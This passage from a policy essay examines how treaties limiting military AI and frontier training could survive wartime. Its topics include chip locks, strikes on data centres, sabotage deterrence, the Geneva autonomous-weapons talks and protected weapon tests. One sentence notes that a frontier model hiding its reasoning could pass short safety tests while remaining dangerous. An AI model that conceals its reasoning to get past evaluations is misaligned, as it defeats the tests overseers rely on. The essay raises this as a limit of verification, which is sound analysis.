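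The warning may be more dependable. If A's chips needed regular approval from abroad, the states giving approval would notice when A stopped asking, even with no inspectors in the country. But they might not know whether A had broken the lock, lost its communications or lost the data centre to a bomb.

Designers would also have to decide whether chips keep running when an approval cannot reach them. If the chips stop, an enemy that disrupts A's communications can also shut down computers that A's hospitals rely on. If they keep running, the lock is weakest in wartime, when the treaty most depends on it.

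### Who may switch off American military AI?

Current American policy conflicts with giving other states this power. NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 order on military and intelligence AI, directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on. The order also forbids outsiders to make major changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

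The order covers what outsiders could do, even if they never do it. Suppose the United States and China each held one of five keys, and American chips ran only if all five states signed. China could stop those chips by refusing, so it would have the forbidden capability even if it signed every time. If the United States could approve its own chips alone, the lock would satisfy the order but be useless. A chip company that issued the licences would also have the forbidden capability, because it could withhold them.

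The order leaves some room for compromise, because it names companies and adversaries but not allies or international bodies, and it covers only AI that national security personnel depend on. A treaty could therefore lock civilian training centres and leave military ones unlocked. But the Pentagon also wants the newest commercial models, so one data centre may serve both military and civilian customers. A government that wanted to race could also use its unlocked military chips.

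The policy has an obvious justification, since an enemy that could switch off the software behind a country's air defences could disable them without attacking. NSPM-11 does not rule out off switches. It requires military AI to be "controllable", defined as allowing people to monitor and correct a system, but under the policy that control should belong to the American government. A later president could replace the order, as Trump replaced Biden's, but seems unlikely to do so during a war.

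### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Amazon confirmed both direct hits, as well as damage to a third site, in Bahrain, from a nearby strike, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls these strikes the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

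The attacks disrupted banking and food-delivery apps. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

Other reported strikes are less certain. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to Lawfare. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* reported that on 1 April Iranian missiles hit a telecoms site in Bahrain that housed Amazon equipment. The next day Iran claimed to have struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but local authorities denied that anything had happened, according to IT Brief Australia.

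It is not publicly known whether any army was using the Amazon sites, and none of these reports describes an attempt to stop the training of a frontier model. The attacks show that cheap drones can disable a data centre for months and that a state at war may be willing to use them for this.

### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Under humanitarian law, a data centre is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test. A data centre that runs targeting software for an army would meet it. A company's contract with the Pentagon would not make all of its data centres targets, because the particular site has to serve the military. A site that trained a military model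 before the war would not be a target on that basis if the army no longer uses it and does not plan to.

An attacker in doubt must presume that a site is civilian. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify how the centres supported the enemy, which an attacker must establish before it attacks. If no army was using the Amazon sites or almost certain to use them later, the strikes were unlawful.

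Many data centres serve armies and civilians at once. On the usual view, military use makes the whole building a target. The United States and Israel do not count damage to its civilian parts when they judge whether an attack is excessive. The ICRC counts this damage, so it would require an attacker to weigh the loss of servers used only by civilians. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all. It also wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep data centres from becoming targets.

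To bomb a civilian data centre lawfully, B would have to show that the site had a present or planned military use and that destroying it would bring a definite advantage. A forbidden training run by A at the site would breach the AI treaty, but would not by itself make the site a lawful target.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists want states to rely on the threat of such attacks. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly and then, if necessary, with open cyber attacks or bombs. Since every state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position.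 To make it more stable, they suggest that states build data centres far from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

War makes the threat easier to carry out. In peacetime B might start a war by bombing A's data centres, but once they are fighting, B is already suffering much of the harm it would have risked. However, the threat deters A only if A can avoid the attack by holding back. If B is going to bomb the data centres anyway because they help A's army, A has little reason not to race.

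Suppose A's data centres are worth 20 to it, and a successful race is worth 10 in peace and 30 in war. If B destroys the data centres, A loses them and gains nothing from racing:

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B destroys them if A races | 50% | 70% |
| Chance that B destroys them if A holds back | 0% | 60% |
| A's expected gain from racing | 5 | 9 |
| A's expected extra loss from racing | 10 | 2 |
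| Does the threat deter A? | Yes | No |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an attack can become more likely even as the threat of it deters less. B's bombs would still stop A's project 70 percent of the time, so sabotage might slow the race even though the threat of it no longer kept A from trying. The threat would also deter more in a limited war. If the United States and China fought around Taiwan but spared each other's territory for fear of nuclear escalation, each would still have data centres to lose.

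States can also respond by protecting their computing. The UAE is revising its plans for a huge AI campus because of the war, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that it now plans several smaller, hardened sites instead of one campus of ten square miles. UNIDIR notes that large data centres are hard to hide and extremely costly to protect, so such changes will take time and money. But A could start before a war. If it split 100,000 chips equally among 20 sites, one surviving site could reach 10^24 FLOP in six days. That site would need 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, unless it could work with other sites. Inspectors would also have 20 places to visit instead of one.

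Sabotage can make inspection harder too. The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants, but the IAEA has not been able to verify Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent since. A raid on A's data centres might similarly slow A's programme but leave B less sure of what A still had. B might then assume the worst and bomb again, or speed up its own programme.

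### Which safeguards would last longest?

| Rank | Safeguard | First weeks of a war | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few chips, and few factories to make more | Still works | Weakens as the state builds or smuggles in more chips |
| 2 | Chips kept in a neutral state | The host can cut off access at once | The host may take sides or come under attack |
| 3 | Hardware locks | Delay and some warning | Weaken as the state works to defeat them |
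| 4 | Threat of sabotage | Easier to carry out, but may deter less | Weakens as states scatter and harden their data centres |
| 5 | Inspections on site | May stop on the first day | May not resume for years |

A shortage of chips ranks first because a government cannot end it by expelling inspectors or breaking a promise. Chips held abroad rank second, though a host country near the fighting may not be safe. Iran attacked the UAE and Bahrain even though neither was at war with it. The ranking also depends on how long the war lasts. In a war of a few weeks, a lock that held for three months might work as well as a shortage of chips.

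Inspections rank last because they are the easiest to stop, but they matter a great deal before the war. If inspectors missed 10,000 of A's chips in peacetime, A would start the war with enough chips to perform 10^24 FLOP in three days, whatever the treaty's cap on chips.

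## Would governments accept such limits, and are there easier designs?

Governments have not yet agreed on binding limits for military AI, even in peacetime. In 2026 the United States declined to sign a non-binding declaration on the subject and joined Russia in opposing negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. A clause that tightens limits in war would require more of both countries than the proposals they turned down.

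### Two more years in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its 128 members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate another on autonomous weapons. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to the legal news site Jurist. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules.

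*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but the account is detailed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text only proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which might or might not be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by 3:30.

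Under the final text, a group of government experts is to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The members will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

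Drafting a whole instrument is a small step forward from the group's previous task, which Bruun and colleagues describe as formulating only "a set of elements of an instrument". But Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding result. Even if every member agreed to a protocol at the end of 2028, it would take effect six months after 20 states had accepted it, so mid-2029 at the earliest.

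### Why the United States and Russia object

On 4 November the United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises its reasons. The US argues that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It also argues that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that such rules avoid a separate legal regime for countries that ratify a treaty. Finally, it says that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can make an attack less dangerous to civilians.

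The argument about speed is strong for a rule that depends on a number, such as a training ceiling, which might need changing every year as algorithms improve. The argument is weaker for a rule against attacking ambulances, which will not go out of date. The argument about civilians may well be right for some weapons, since a drone that steers itself to a tank after losing its radio link may be less likely to crash into a house. But only tests can show which weapons are safer for civilians, so this argument is also a reason to require tests.

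Russia also argues that existing law is enough, and wants any rules to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. China's position is less clear. According to Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, it has occasionally supported some kind of ban while its army tries to automate nearly every part of warfare.

Another worry is that a treaty would hold back only the countries that complied with it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the United States had this concern, and some supporters of limits share it. According to RBC-Ukraine, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do.

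The weapons convention already deals with part of this problem. Under Article 7, a protocol binds a state at war only towards enemies that have also accepted it or agreed to apply it. So a member fighting Russia would not have to follow an autonomous weapons protocol that Russia had rejected. But the article does not help against an enemy that joins the protocol and cheats.

Campaigners reply that rivals have signed important treaties before. Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) notes that states agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. The second example also supports the sceptics, because the Soviet Union signed the convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme. The United States had already given up its own germ weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they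 had little military use, so Soviet cheating harmed it less than it might have. Few governments believe AI has little military use.

### The summit in Spain and the Manchester Compact

In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible military use of AI. The organisers offered them a non-binding 20-point declaration that covered human oversight of AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). About a third of the countries signed it at the summit, but the United States and China did not.

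By 26 February, 40 countries had endorsed the 2026 declaration, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. More than 50 had endorsed the document from the first summit in 2023, and more than 60 the one from 2024. The 2026 declaration was the first that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

Apart from disagreement about AI, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to delegates cited in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Better relations might therefore bring back some signatures without any change to the text.

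The newest proposal, from Britain, covers advanced AI in general. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. It plans to use the position to promote a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026). Britain will have to overcome American reservations and accommodate Chinese ambitions on a tight schedule, according to the Greek news site Enikos, summarising Politico's reporting.

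Britain has been more cautious about limits on weapons. In October, 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a strict mandate to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons during 2027. Britain did not back the call, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian.

### Has anyone proposed stricter limits in wartime?

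None of these governments appears to have proposed a limit that tightens when fighting starts, and the Red Cross has not asked for one. After the Geneva conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council on 24 November. The full title of her speech, ICRC's *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026), states a flat rule that none of these should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control". The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also wants flat bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

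This is not very surprising, since governments that think machines should never choose to kill people have no reason to propose a ban that takes effect only in wartime, and those that reject binding rules in peacetime are very unlikely to accept stricter ones while they are fighting.

Like wartime limits, a protocol to the weapons convention would apply mostly during fighting, because the convention mainly governs how armies use weapons in armed conflict. The convention's rule against leaving during a war would also cover the protocol. The United States, Russia and China all accepted that rule when they joined the convention, which suggests that major powers will agree not to withdraw during a war if they find the treaty's other terms acceptable.

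### A flat limit low enough for wartime

A treaty could apply its wartime limit all the time, for example by permanently capping training runs at 10^23 FLOP. This would avoid arguments about whether a war had begun. A permanent limit on how much testing can be shortened would also address haste in peacetime.

Once fighting started, though, a belligerent would have as much reason to break the flat limit as a tightened one, because both would be equally strict by then. The flat limit helps mainly because A would have no lawful models above 10^23 FLOP to start from when the war began.

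Major powers would be very unlikely to sign. The ceiling would be about a thirtieth of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which itself used far less than the largest models of 2025. The United States and China would have to give up most of their AI development every year to prevent a danger that might arise in a war they hoped to avoid.

Governments are more likely to accept a flat ban on something narrower. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A commission of experts advising the military AI summits recommended a similar rule in 2025. Neither government gave up much, since no leader wants software to start a nuclear war. But for the same reason, the rule does little to limit drones or targeting software that an army rushes to the front.

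### Tests that no emergency can waive

A treaty could let armies shorten most tests in an emergency but protect a few. For A's drones, the protected list might be:

- repeated approaches to decoy ambulances, civilians and surrendering soldiers
- a check that the drones stop on command and behave safely when they lose contact
- one run as long as the longest that troops will need
- an automatic rerun of recorded trials after every software update

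This need not take months. Suppose each drone has a probability *p* of attacking a decoy ambulance whenever it approaches one. The chance that it makes *n* approaches without attacking is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls just below 5 percent after 59 approaches if *p* is 5 percent, and after 299 if *p* is 1 percent. The Mark 14's designers relied on two shots, but thirty drones could make 299 approaches in ten flights each, so A could find out within days whether its drones attack ambulances more than about once in a hundred approaches.

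The result holds only for conditions like those in the trial. Drones that pass in summer may fail in snow, and an enemy may disguise its tanks in a way nobody thought to test. Officials might also start to treat the short list as sufficient, so the treaty should keep the full six months as the normal requirement. Any army that cuts them short should have to finish the rest later.

The short list addresses wartime haste directly and gives a belligerent less reason to break it than a long list would. Suppose that skipping four months of tests is worth 30 to A, spread evenly over the weeks. Skipping two weeks of tests is then worth about 3.5, less than the 8 that A would lose in the earlier wartime example if the agreement collapsed. But B may never discover that A skipped the tests, and then A would lose nothing. A's own officers and parliament would therefore have to do most of the enforcement.

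Major powers might accept the content of such limits more readily than a binding treaty. American policy already requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons. The Geneva experts' draft includes measures to prevent harm throughout a weapon's life, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) argued that these should carry as much weight as the rest of the text. A short list of tests would fit among these measures. The United States could adopt the list in a non-binding instrument without changing much of its stated practice, but it would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors see the results.

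The same approach is harder for frontier models. A treaty could require a few safety tests before an army uses one, but a model that hides its reasoning may pass a short test and still be dangerous. A protected list of tests might therefore create false confidence in these models.

### Looser rules for defence, if states disclose them

A treaty could also permit an army under attack to field some defensive systems early. For instance, A might use its drones after two months of testing, but only to intercept missiles and drones flying towards its territory. It would have to notify the treaty body within 72 hours and list the tests it had skipped. The permission would end after 90 days unless A renewed it.

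Allowing exceptions would give a government less reason to abandon the rest of the treaty, as escape clauses do in trade agreements. It would also fit Russia's demand that limits be balanced against defence interests and the American argument that autonomy can protect civilians. Both countries might find such a treaty easier to sign than one without exceptions.

But a defensive weapon can still kill the wrong people, as the Patriot did when it shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The interceptors would still need the tests that no emergency can waive. Governments would also stretch the word "defensive", since nearly every government at war says it is defending itself. Limiting the permission to targeting incoming weapons without crews would be safer than basing it on who started the war. An army could still break that limit by turning its interceptors against trucks.

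A belligerent would use the permission but might not report it, because doing so could reveal a weakness. If A told B that its interceptors had never flown in fog, B would attack in fog. The treaty body would have to keep the details secret until the war ended and tell other members only that A had used the exception. Even then, A might fear a leak. The permission should not cover training limits, since exceeding those is hard to undo.

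### Hotlines and notice of incidents

Under crisis measures, states would agree to keep a line open between their military commands and to tell one another when an AI system did something they had not intended. These measures would place no limits on AI. If state A's drones hit one of state B's ambulances, A would report the malfunction at once, ground the drones and offer the data from their recorders.

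The notice might stop B from answering an accident with a deliberate attack, though it would not make A test its drones longer. B would have good reason to suspect a lie, so the notice would be more believable if A sent it before B complained and if A also made a sacrifice, such as grounding the whole swarm.

Enemies keep some channels open when both sides benefit. Russia and Ukraine, for example, have exchanged prisoners throughout their war. But a hotline fails if one side doesn't answer, which can happen even in peacetime. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. A treaty could let a neutral state pass on the messages. Messages sent this way would be slower but harder to refuse in public.

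Major powers are more likely to agree to incident reporting than to anything else on the list. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed an agreement in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents. The proposed Manchester Compact also includes incident reporting. It would slow a government down very little, although officials may hesitate to reveal that an important weapon does not work.

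### How the designs compare

| Design | Does it address wartime haste? | Would a belligerent keep it? | Might major powers sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening clause | Yes, in the wars it covers | Doubtful, because the limit tightens as the temptation grows | Very unlikely |
| Flat limit at the wartime level | Yes, and haste in peacetime too | Doubtful, for much the same reason | Very unlikely, except for narrow bans |
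| Tests that no emergency can waive | Yes for weapons, less for frontier models | More likely, because the delay is short, but cheating is easy to hide | Possibly, in a non-binding text |
| Looser rules for defence, with disclosure | Partly, by confining it to fewer uses | Likely to use the permission, less likely to report it | Possibly |
| Hotlines and incident notices | No, but they may limit the consequences | Likely while both sides fear escalation | Most likely |

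Major powers are generally least likely to sign the designs that would slow armies most. The short list of tests is the best compromise, at least for drones and targeting software, and it works well with a hotline because tests cannot catch every fault. These judgements are rough. No treaty has tried such a list, and the American position could change with the next president.

### With or without the major powers

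Supporters of binding rules could also stop waiting for Russia and the United States. The UN General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, or a group of states can negotiate outside the UN. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, recommend following the example of the cluster munitions treaty. A group of states, frustrated by vetoes in the weapons convention, launched separate talks in 2007 with an agreed goal, a two-year deadline and decisions by vote. The resulting treaty has 111 members. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues think the treaty still damages the reputation of states that use these weapons.

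They also found that nearly 40 percent of 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight, so governments evidently will sign limits that nobody checks. A treaty listing protected tests could also go unchecked, with every army reporting that its own weapons had passed.

Without the United States and China, a treaty could do little about frontier training. It might do more about drones, which many smaller countries build or buy. Members could agree to buy only weapons that had passed the protected tests, and manufacturers elsewhere would then have to run the tests to keep those customers. That pressure would be weakest during a war, when a member under attack might take any drone it could get.
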